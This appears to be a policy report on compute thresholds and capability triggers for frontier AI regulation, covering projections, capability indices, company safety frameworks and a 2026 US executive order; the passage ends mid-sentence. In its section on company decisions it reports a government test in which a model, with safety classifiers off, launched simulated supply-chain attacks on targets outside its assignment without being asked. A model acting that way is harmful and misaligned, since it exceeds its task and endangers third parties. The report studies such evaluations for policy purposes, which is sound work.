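*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated how many models this growth would bring under regulation. It used Epoch AI's records of notable models released between 2017 and 2023 to model how future releases would be distributed by training compute, then counted the models above each compute threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) made a separate projection based on investment and how developers divide their compute among models.

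| Projection | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, by the end of 2025 | 7 |
| Kumar and Manning, by the end of 2026 | 24 |
| Kumar and Manning, by the end of 2027 | 47 |
| Kumar and Manning, by the end of 2028 | 81 |
| Epoch AI, by 2026 | 10 |
| Epoch AI, by 2030 | More than 200 |

Kumar and Manning's figures are medians with wide ranges. Their 90 percent interval for the end of 2028 runs from 45 to 148 models. They expect 165 models above the EU's 10^25 line by then. Erben and colleagues also forecast the number of models above that line, at three dates up to August 2026. Their intervals stretched from 25 models to 2,007, which is too wide for a regulator to plan staffing.

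Kumar and Manning put the actual number of models, as of April 2025, at 2 above 10^26 and about 30 above 10^25. This count is now eighteen months old and can't show which projection is closer. A newer count would rely heavily on outside estimates. Both numbers will likely keep rising, though, because models that cross a fixed threshold stay above it and new ones keep crossing it.

Whether these additional models are false positives depends on what the threshold is for. If Epoch AI's projection holds, a model that just crosses 10^26 in 2030 would have been trained with no more than a thousandth of the compute of that year's largest. It would be a false positive under a law meant to cover the most advanced models, but not under one meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger, since better methods should make it more capable than a 10^26 model from 2025. However, the second law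 would miss equally capable models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the compute, which would be false negatives. A level of ability that was dangerous in 2025 might also no longer be dangerous by 2030 if society adapts, for instance by using newer models to defend against older ones.

### Repairs to the measure

The simplest fix is to raise the threshold in step with the largest training runs, which keeps the list of covered models short. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing it twice a year, so each threshold would have to allow for compute roughly doubling before the next review. But if the threshold rises fourfold a year while the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold, then a year from now a model as capable as one at today's threshold will need only 1/12 of the compute at the new threshold, and after two years only 1/144. Ball objects that such a law would bind only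 the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller developers would soon reach the same abilities outside it. He is right about the smaller developers, but a duty on the largest companies still has some value because their testing is voluntary and could stop.

Lowering the threshold covers more of those capable small models, but it also covers many old and inefficient ones. In the April 2025 count, lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 increased the number of models covered about fifteenfold. To hold the 2023 level of capability constant at the 3x rate, the US threshold would now have to be about 3.7 × 10^24. Falcon 180B would be just above that threshold, while the small Llama model that outperforms Falcon would still be well below it. Erben and colleagues mention adding a cutoff by development date to exclude older models. This would exclude Falcon but not newer models that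 use compute inefficiently, and the Llama model would still not be covered.

A second fix is to count more of the compute. Erben and colleagues propose to include by default all computation that directly changes the final model's parameters, as well as computation that produces training data specific to that model. The second part matters for systems like AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move in its practice games took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while learning from that move took about 10^11. Counting only the learning step would have missed more than 99 percent of the compute.

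This fix prevents large omissions, but it can't correct for some operations adding more capability than others. Erben and colleagues would exempt techniques that together use less than 20 percent of total compute from detailed tracking, unless the regulator asks about them. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, the reasoning training that turned GPT-4o into o1 would fall within this exemption. Erben and colleagues also give a smaller example, in which one late training stage of Tülu 405B, an openly documented model, raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. That stage took about 5 × 10^20 operations, compared with roughly 4 × 10^25 for the original training.

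Counting all compute can also produce false positives. If a developer merges several independently trained models, adding up their compute overstates what the merged model can do. A better formula would give more weight to the operations that add more capability, but Epoch AI says researchers don't yet understand how each stage contributes, let alone how the stages interact.

The remaining option is to set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for example at one-tenth of its compute. Kumar and Manning find that this would cover a stable 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. This is the best of these fixes for a regulator with a fixed staff and a mandate to watch the frontier, because it keeps the number of covered models from growing and doesn't need constant revision.

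A threshold set at a fraction of the largest training run doesn't correspond to any fixed level of capability. On Epoch AI's projection, a threshold at one-tenth of the largest run would be 100 times the compute of 2025's largest model by 2030. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, matching that 2025 model would by then take only 1/243 of its original compute, which is less than 1/24,000 of the threshold. The rule also depends on knowing the size of the largest run, so the leading company could influence other companies' obligations somewhat through what it discloses and when. A single unusually large run could exempt several competitors from the law without making their models any safer. Developers would also find it harder to plan, since they couldn't be sure where the threshold would be when their training began.

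All of these repairs still miss some capable models that use little compute. Erben and colleagues propose that regulators investigate any model that performs unusually well for the compute its developer declares. They mainly want to catch underreporting, but the check would also flag honestly reported models that perform well with little compute. Regulators would have to measure what models can do in order to use it.

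## What would a capability trigger measure?

A capability trigger could be based on a model's general ability, how it compares with the best models available, whether it has a specific dangerous skill, or an estimate of the harm it is likely to cause. Each design would cover a different set of models.

EU law already contains a capability test. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", evaluated with suitable tools such as benchmarks. A model is presumed to meet this test if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can add benchmarks and indicators by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The EU could therefore rely more on capability without changing its basic legal test, but it would need a way to measure capability.

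### A score for general capability

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, offer one. They wrote the study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, though it doesn't represent the Commission's position. They ran 33 models on four existing benchmarks covering general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics (MATH level 5) and short programming tasks (HumanEval). They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for 69 percent of the variation, and they treat it as general capability:

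score = 2.60K + 3.27S + 2.30M + 1.98P − 5.25

K, S, M and P are the model's results in general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, each as a fraction between 0 and 1. GPT-4o's results were 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902, which give a score of 0.99 with unrounded weights. Hobbhahn and colleagues use that score as an example cut-off, which would cover Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, at 1.11, but not Mistral Large, at 0.94. They leave the choice of reference model to the regulator, though by July 2025 they thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic.

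Most developers wouldn't have to run every test. A model that scored below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro would be exempt at once, and a second round of cheap tests would exempt more. Only the remaining models would take the expensive tests, which involve longer programming tasks. As a rule of thumb, Hobbhahn and colleagues consider a benchmark too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days to set up and run. Testing in stages weakens Transformer's argument that every developer would face costly testing without a compute filter. A general score could be a cheap filter, but only for models that already exist.

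Removing any one benchmark changed the ranking of models only slightly. However, the trial was a proof of concept, and it ranked DeepSeek-R1 third from the bottom because the model kept running out of tokens before answering.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea on a larger scale. It uses the equation from Ho and colleagues to combine 41 benchmarks, and models don't all have to take the same ones. Models that have taken several benchmarks show how hard those benchmarks are relative to each other. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the second is harder, and a good result on it counts for more. This lets Epoch AI compare a 2023 model with a 2026 model even if the tests that challenged the older one are now too easy to be useful.

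Benchmarks also differ in how sharply they separate models. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4, but Epoch AI expects quite different results on them:

| ECI score | Expected result on WeirdML | Expected result on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI is therefore better at distinguishing models whose capability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML distinguishes models over a wider range. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and reports a 90 percent interval for each model's score. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so a score only shows how capable a model is relative to others.

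### A position relative to the best models

Article 3(64) of the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as ones that "match or exceed" those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* repeats the definition and justifies it on the grounds that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities. The definition doesn't specify how many models count as the most advanced or how close a model must come to match them. On a strict reading, only models as capable as the leader would qualify. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that the regulator choose a group of leading models and set the cut-off between the weakest model in the group and the strongest model outside it. They would update the cut-off every six months, so some models would drop out of the category as newer ones overtook them.

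Two other definitions use a period of time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months", as measured by "a range of conventional performance benchmarks or high-risk capability assessments". The Forum uses this definition for membership, and made it broader than the current state of the art so that more organizations could take part. That reason is sensible for an industry body but has little to do with how dangerous a model is.

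In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent audits for general-purpose models and systems whose results across a wide range of general benchmarks are "no more than a year behind" the best available. They consider this similar to the Forum's definition, except that it includes systems, meaning models together with the software around them. Including systems would also capture gains from better tools.

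The Forum's wording also requires a year of wide deployment before a model raises the bar for others, so a powerful model that its developer keeps in-house never raises it. Brundage and colleagues refer to the state of the art without this condition. A regulator using their definition would therefore have to decide whether unreleased models count, and find out how good they are.

### The index as a legal line

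In September 2026 the highest ECI score was 167, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the frontier had been rising by about 15 points a year. A regulator could translate "no more than a year behind" as:

167 − 15 = 152

Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.4, would be covered, and GPT-5, at 150.0, would not. Under the index's equation, a model at 152 should score about 4 percentage points higher than GPT-5 on WeirdML and 8 points higher on ARC-AGI, which are small differences on which to base a legal duty.

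The answer also depends on how the regulator calculates "a year behind". If it assumes progress of 14 points a year, the line would be 153, and Gemini 3 Pro would clear it by only 0.4 points. The regulator could instead use the score of the best model from a year earlier. That was GPT-5, released in August 2025, which would be exactly on the line at 150. GPT-5 would also satisfy the Forum's definition on this index, because no other model with a year of wide deployment scored higher. A statute would have to specify the method, since "a year behind" alone doesn't settle whether GPT-5 is covered.

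A fixed line at 150 would keep both models covered permanently. Under the moving line, Gemini 3 Pro would drop out about five weeks later if the trend continued smoothly. By September 2027 the line would reach 167, and GPT-6 Astra would be close to the cutoff.

Even with a fixed threshold, a model's score can change slightly without any new test of that model, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results arrive. Epoch may also reconsider which two models set the scale. A law that used such an index would work better if it named a reference model instead of a score and specified which version of the index applies. Otherwise, a private organization could change a company's legal duties by adding benchmarks.

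### If danger does not depend on rank

The definitions based on rank would regulate only the newest and best models. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen is still dangerous after a competitor releases a better one.

Suppose, for illustration, that models become dangerous at an ECI score of 150. When the frontier stood at 140, a line 15 points behind it would have been at 125, and every model it covered would have been harmless. The line matches the danger level only when the frontier is at 165. After that, some dangerous models fall below the line. In September 2026 these are the models scoring between 150 and 152, and a year later, on the same trend, they would be those from 150 up to 167. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, matching GPT-5's ability would by then take about a ninth of the compute it took in 2025. The law would stop covering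 this level of ability just as many more developers could afford to reach it.

The strongest reason to use rank is that nobody knows what level of capability is dangerous. New abilities will probably appear first in the leading models, so a regulator looking for surprises should examine those. A threshold based on rank also keeps the number of covered models manageable. In some fields, danger may depend partly on rank. For example, a defender with a newer model might find and fix software flaws before an attacker with an older one could exploit them. This argument is less convincing for biology, because better models don't automatically produce vaccines or hospital beds.

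Brundage and colleagues point out another weakness of time-based lines. If progress slowed sharply, very few systems would be in scope, and if it sped up, many more would be. With the frontier at 167, progress of 5 points a year would put the line at 162, and 30 points a year would put it at 137. Neither shift would help a regulator judge whether a model at 150 is dangerous.

A fixed capability threshold has the opposite problem. As methods improve, more ordinary products would cross it, including those of small companies. Regulating them would be reasonable if the ability were still dangerous, but wasteful if society had adapted to it. Someone would have to review the threshold from time to time and be willing to raise or even remove it.

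The Center for Data Innovation wants its capability-based definition to track catastrophic risk, citing Article 3(64) as a precedent, but also to keep the category of covered models relatively small. These aims will conflict once many models have dangerous capabilities, because Congress or the testing body would then have to choose between covering them all and keeping the list short.

### A named dangerous ability

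A more direct approach is to name the ability that lawmakers fear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report on industry practice, gives a typical example from companies' safety frameworks: the ability to help people who have only basic technical training build and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Companies also assess whether models can automate sophisticated cyberattacks or carry out AI research on their own.

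*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, gives the example of a law that sets a threshold for performance on benchmarks that involve finding software vulnerabilities. It compares this to the US limit on lead in children's products, which laboratories check by testing the product itself. The comparison only partly fits, because lead is itself the hazard, while a benchmark score is only a sign of one.

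Turning a named ability into a working trigger takes five steps: describing the threat, finding the capability that would enable it, choosing a test, setting a cut-off, and deciding what to do with unclear results. The biology example shows what each involves.

The regulator begins with a scenario that specifies who might cause the harm and what help they would need. In this example, a small group with basic scientific training tries to make a biological weapon with a model's help. A state laboratory would be a different scenario, because its staff already have most of the knowledge and would benefit only from a more capable model. The Forum says developers usually build such scenarios from historical data and expert analysis of what models are likely to be able to do.

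Next, experts identify a bottleneck, a missing skill that currently stops most people in the scenario. The Forum's example is practical laboratory skill, so the relevant capability is guiding a novice through laboratory work and helping when something goes wrong. A model that can't do this leaves the bottleneck in place, even if it knows a lot of biology.

The test has to show whether the model has that capability. Testers could give the model troubleshooting questions in virology, some with images, that specialists have also answered. A stronger and more expensive option is a controlled trial in which novices attempt a safe stand-in for the task, some with the model and some without. In either case, testers should use a version of the model with fewer safety restrictions, because a refusal can hide an ability that a determined user could still reach. They should also give the model tools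 that such a user could obtain.

Developers often set the cut-off at the performance of human experts. The Forum says that if a novice with a model's help still performs well below expert level, that is evidence that the bottleneck remains. Suppose that specialists average 50 percent on the troubleshooting questions, and the regulator treats that as the dangerous level. With a safety margin of 10 points, the trigger would fire at 40 percent. The margin allows for errors in the test and for better prompts or tools that appear after release. The Forum acknowledges that using experts as the cut-off means assuming that help below their level isn't dangerous enough to matter.

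The last step is to set a rule for borderline results. Suppose a model scores 37 percent, with a margin of error from 33 to 41, and the threshold falls within that range. The model is exempt if the law requires proof that it crossed the threshold, but the trigger applies if the developer has to rule out a crossing. The Forum says developers may choose to send too many models for further testing, because missing a dangerous ability is worse than running an extra test. That caution makes sense for safeguards, but it is harder to defend when deciding which companies a statute covers, because a wide margin of error could bring the developer of a harmless model under the law.

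The regulator also has to decide how long a result remains valid. A model that fails the test with today's tools may pass a few months later with better ones, so the rule should set a date for retesting.

This method is better at clearing models than at proving them dangerous. If a skill is essential, a model that can't supply it can't make the scenario possible on its own. Even with a model that supplies the skill, a novice may still face other obstacles, such as getting materials. But if experts misjudge which skill holds novices back, a model could fail the test and still help in some other way. The Forum adds that people might combine two models that each supply a skill the other lacks.

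The same steps work for cyberattacks. Testers can ask a model to break into purpose-built systems whose difficulty they have calibrated against human experts. These exercises capture only part of a real attack, so a regulator would need a larger safety margin or a more realistic second test. For AI research, testers can compare a model's work on engineering problems with expert solutions.

### An estimate of risk or harm

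Lawmakers could instead set a limit on the risk itself. For one scenario, a simple version of the calculation is:

expected extra deaths per year = serious attempts × increase in the chance of success × deaths per success

In a hypothetical case, ten groups make a serious attempt each year, a model raises each group's chance of success from 1 to 3 percent, and each success kills 1,000 people. The model then adds 10 × 0.02 × 1,000, or 200, expected deaths a year. If only one group tries, the figure is 20. A controlled trial with novices could help estimate how much the model raises the chance of success, but no model evaluation can establish how many groups will try, so assessors who agree on every test result could still differ tenfold in their estimates of the risk.

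The Frontier Model Forum describes an alternative called an outcome-based threshold, citing Meta's 2025 framework. The developer names an intolerable outcome, describes scenarios that could lead to it, and tests whether the model could "uniquely enable" one of them. This avoids the need to estimate a precise probability, but it shares some of the problems of ranking models against each other, because "uniquely" makes the result depend on what other models can do. If an earlier model already gives the same help, a new one adds nothing unique, so the first dangerous release could make it easier for later ones to pass.

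Harm also depends on how many people use a model and for what. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the number of commercial users could identify models that many businesses depend on, and the AI Act lets the Commission consider whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. Counting business users is a reasonable measure for failures that spread through the economy. It has little bearing on a single act of misuse, which takes only one user, and it can't be done before release.

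### How the designs compare

| What the trigger measures | Closeness to harm | Coverage | Ease of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability, with a fixed line | Indirect, through broad ability | All broadly capable models, in growing numbers; misses dangerous specialists | Fairly easy with existing benchmarks |
| Position relative to the best | Indirect, and weaker as dangerous abilities spread | A short list of leading models; misses older models and dangerous specialists | Fairly easy, but needs current scores for competitors |
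| A named dangerous ability | More direct | Any model with the ability, including specialists; misses dangers nobody has named | Harder; needs experts and less restricted models |
| Estimated risk or harm | Most direct | Depends on which scenarios the assessors include | Hardest; needs facts that no model test can supply |

The gap for specialized models matters most in biology. Epoch AI says that a highly specialized model may receive a low ECI score despite being very capable in its field. A model trained mainly on biological data could therefore score far below 150 and still be more useful to an attacker than GPT-5. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own definition and suggest several thresholds, one for general capability and others for specific risks. Meeting any one of them would be enough.

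The benchmark-based designs may also be easier for outsiders to check than compute is. Bommasani and colleagues observe that other people can repeat an evaluation, while checking a compute figure may require monitoring the developer's computing resources. Heim and Koessler, however, rated compute higher for ease of outside checking. Both views are plausible because ease of checking depends on access to the model. Anyone who can use a released model can repeat a general benchmark on it, but a proper test for a dangerous ability requires a version that the developer doesn't release.

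Letting developers decide whether a law covers them would avoid the access problem but create a worse one. Bommasani and colleagues warn that many companies may conclude they are exempt, and cite earlier AI policy in New York as an example. They generally advise choosing the measure that fits the law's purpose. For a law like SB 53, which is about mass death and billion-dollar damage, that suggests testing for named dangerous abilities, with a general score as an easier first check to decide which models to test first. A law that used the general score this way would still need a separate rule for specialist models, such as a duty to test any model trained largely on biological data.

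## What has happened where capability triggers are already in use?

By late 2026, AI companies were using their own capability triggers to decide when their models needed safeguards, and the US government was using a classified capability test to identify models it wanted to examine before release. Both tested for specific dangerous abilities, mainly in cybersecurity and biology.

### How companies turn a test result into a duty

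Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI first runs automated tests on a model. If the scores are high enough to suggest that the model may have crossed a threshold, staff can look more closely, for instance by bringing in outside experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends a classification, and OpenAI's leadership decides. Models at the High level need adequate safeguards before release, and models at the Critical level also need them during development.

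In cybersecurity, a High model removes an existing bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model could find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. These descriptions contain no scores, so someone has to decide which targets count as well defended and how many systems are "many".

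Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also ties safeguards to capability thresholds. CB-1 covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones, which could do far more damage. Safeguards for a model past CB-1 include classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that writes its own trigger can therefore keep the threshold but weaken the consequence of crossing it.

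### Three company decisions in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5, 2026. It was the first launch that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) presents this as a precaution, because the company lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but couldn't rule it out. The tests mattered mainly because they didn't clear the model. OpenAI made the final judgment internally and applied its safeguards for High models.

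Anthropic had reasoned the same way in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the relevant weapons threshold. Both companies thus put the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. This makes the trigger hard to evaluate afterward, because OpenAI never claimed that GPT-5.3-Codex had crossed the threshold, and later evidence that it hadn't would not show that the decision was wrong.

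OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra. On August 7 it said it couldn't rule out that the unreleased model was Critical in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On September 1 the company named Astra its first Critical model. It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities, and two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI therefore restricted internal work because of uncertainty about the model's capabilities, more than three weeks before formally classifying it.

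Astra also had more outside scrutiny. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted it for US government review, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested it before release. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Nobody had asked Astra to attack, and the targets were outside its assignment. The Next Web reported these figures on September 28 in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), almost four weeks after the release began.

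AISI's result supports OpenAI's caution but doesn't show that Astra meets the Critical threshold. AISI measured how often a model attacks without instructions in one simulated setting, while the threshold concerns what a model can do against many real, well-defended systems. AISI also had no power to change the classification.

Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, shows how much the wording of a threshold matters. The company judged that the model had passed the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. It had reached the same judgment in June about Claude Mythos 5, although its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A regulator worried about well-resourced groups might have reached a different judgment from the same test results.

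Because Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 below CB-2, the model needed only the protections for known weapons. Some users do seem to attempt the kind of misuse those protections are meant to stop. In September, according to CBS News, Anthropic reported shutting down several potential efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that might have led to biological weapons. The report doesn't include the number of attempts the company missed.

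In each case the developer wrote the threshold and made the final decision about a product it wanted to sell. Two of the three decisions still led to restrictions on the product, which is some evidence that these thresholds can constrain a company. But a finding of danger can also benefit the developer, because a reputation for building unusually powerful models has commercial value.

### Executive Order 14409

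In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities and strictly limited the model's release. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, after calling off an earlier signing because he didn't want to slow innovation. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days with a new model, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), but the final order allows up to 30.

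Section 3 of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified process for benchmarking advanced cyber capabilities. It also required them to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency determines whether a model meets that threshold after consulting other officials.

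That phrase is ambiguous. Grammatically, it refers to setting the threshold, and the order doesn't separately specify who applies the threshold to each model. Most commentators assume the director does both. For example, *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) states that the director makes the final decision on whether a given model crosses the threshold.

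The order also called for a voluntary framework through which a developer can do the following:

- ask the government whether a model still in development meets the designation;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

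In the text, the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners receive the model, so the public may have to wait longer. News reports often describe it instead as a period before public release.

This is a scope trigger based on capability, and the order doesn't mention training compute. Developers put forward their own models for testing, so the approach works only if they take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to participate, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen wouldn't qualify on that ground.

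Section 3 states that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The administration had little choice, according to a commentary in Just Security, a law and policy journal. A licensing requirement would have needed authority from an existing or new statute, and the order invokes neither. Without that authority, the commentary argues, the courts would quickly have blocked the requirement.

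### What became public after August

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was complete but gave no details (CBS News, 2026, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026) gives the number of organizations with early access.

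| Part of the arrangement | What the public knows |
|---|---|
| Cyber benchmarks | Classified |
| Threshold for a covered model | Classified |
| Framework for developers | Unclassified, but the White House hasn't published it |
| Who takes part, and the results | Neither the government nor the companies have to disclose this |
| Organizations with early access | Roughly 100, as of August; no published selection criteria |

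Officials told companies on August 4 that the framework applies to closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking capabilities, according to people familiar with the meeting who are cited in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). The same people said that companies and the White House could interpret "state of the art" differently. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while SpaceX and Meta might not.

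If this account is right, the government's trigger depends partly on rank, so a model could leave the category while it is still dangerous.

The framework also exempts open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The exemption covers Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (2026). The framework therefore treats open and closed models with the same hacking ability differently, even though a developer can withdraw only a closed model after release. The exemption probably reflects competition with China. Agencies can still test an open model without the developer's cooperation, but only after its public release.

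It is unclear how much the government has used the framework. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was in talks with developers. He didn't say whether the arrangement was fully running or whether anyone had shared an unreleased model, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). Shortly afterward, in a statement about Astra, Altman called the review "productive" but, as far as the public record shows, nobody announced a designation.

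The White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let the US government test their newest models before sharing them with AISI, as Mint reported in *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* (2026), citing Politico. Anthropic didn't give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. If testing in that order becomes routine, a classified American test could delay or replace one of the few outside tests whose results sometimes become public.

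The framework was still unpublished on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026). No designation or change to the threshold appears to have become public by early December. On December 3, officials met companies that had signed a separate White House accord on AI safety. The signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place by January 31, 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The milestones announced at the meeting depend on dates, not on what a model can do.

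### Secrecy and the NSA director's two roles

The best reason to classify the tests is that publishing them would help attackers. Hickok, who is otherwise critical of the order, acknowledges that secrecy keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. Secrecy also makes the tests harder to game, since developers can't train a model to fail questions they have never seen. This partly answers Heim and Koessler's concern that developers can circumvent capability tests more easily than compute thresholds.

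National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross argues that the framework has to stay flexible. He said a regulatory regime "would be obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the necessary process. Fast progress is a good reason to make a threshold easy to update, but the government could still publish each update.

De Mooy accepts that governments may review such models before release and keep some technical details secret, but she wants the threshold to be public. Export controls have long worked this way. The government published limits on encryption key length and computer hardware performance so companies could work out their obligations, but it kept its assessment methods classified. She thinks a developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether its model will face review.

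The comparison supports separating the threshold from the test, but hacking ability has no unit as clear as key length. A published description, such as the ability to break into a defended network without help, would not tell developers how the government measures that ability, but they would know much more than they do now. De Mooy suggests adding a public screen based on compute or capability.

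The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) is more concerned about who decides. It reads the order as letting the NSA director both set the standard and judge whether a model meets it. Nobody outside the government checks the result, so errors may go unnoticed. The director must consult other officials, but they all work for the same administration.

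The Federation proposes adding an outside assessor. It suggests federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure facilities and experience in cybersecurity. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation concedes that another assessor would add time and cost. It also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners.

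This would solve only part of the problem. The research centers don't depend on AI developers for money, but the ones the Federation names work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would probably catch technical mistakes but would be less able to resist pressure from the department, for example to designate one company's model and spare another's.

A company that disagrees with a designation has no published route of appeal. De Mooy would require the government to give the company a written explanation and let it appeal to another authority. She also points out that nobody knows what happens when the 30 days run out. She would allow release by default unless the government invokes a specific legal power. Hickok adds that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal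 agencies.

### The restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department acted without waiting for the new threshold. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality at that scale, so it shut both models off for everyone, according to *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Small Wars Journal's summary of an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. The shutdown lasted 19 days.

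OpenAI then previewed its GPT-5.6 models, including Sol, on June 26, starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Altman said the company had planned an open launch. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI complied but objected to making such arrangements permanent. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch.

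In both cases the government appears to have acted because of what the models could do. The Congressional Research Service describes the suspended Anthropic model as "showing advanced cyber capabilities". But nobody had published a threshold, a test result or a rule for lifting the restrictions. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that the procedures, standards and definitions under the executive order were still unpublished in July.

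Outsiders can't tell why the two companies got different treatment. Anthropic's models may have been more dangerous, or officials may have found a gentler method by the time OpenAI was ready. *A De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, points out that the administration had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February, and warns that a president could use the same discretion to punish an opponent. It offers no proof that this happened here, and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. A published capability threshold would have given outsiders a standard for checking whether it was.

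The article also argues that these restrictions turned a voluntary program into licensing in practice. Conner wrote both this article and the October piece, so the two aren't independent. But the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the political right, reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the government's review would be risky, especially if safety concerns emerged later. Companies also have good reason to volunteer after just seeing a competitor's models go offline for nearly three weeks.

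These events are weaker evidence about the order's own trigger, because the agencies had until August 1 to build it. But they show that a government without a published trigger can still restrict a model because of its capabilities, and that the restriction may affect more people than intended. The June 12 order concerned foreign users, but it also cut off Americans. A trigger that specified the response in advance could have given Anthropic time to prepare a narrower response.

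### How much a few decisions can prove

The public can see when a trigger fires but rarely learns when it misses a dangerous model. In each case here, a company or government was already worried about the model, so the cases don't show how many other models had the same ability and went unnoticed. Missing such models is the most important error when a capability test decides which models a law covers.

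Even a perfect record would prove little with so few cases. Suppose a trigger misses one dangerous model in four. The chance that it correctly flags five in a row is:

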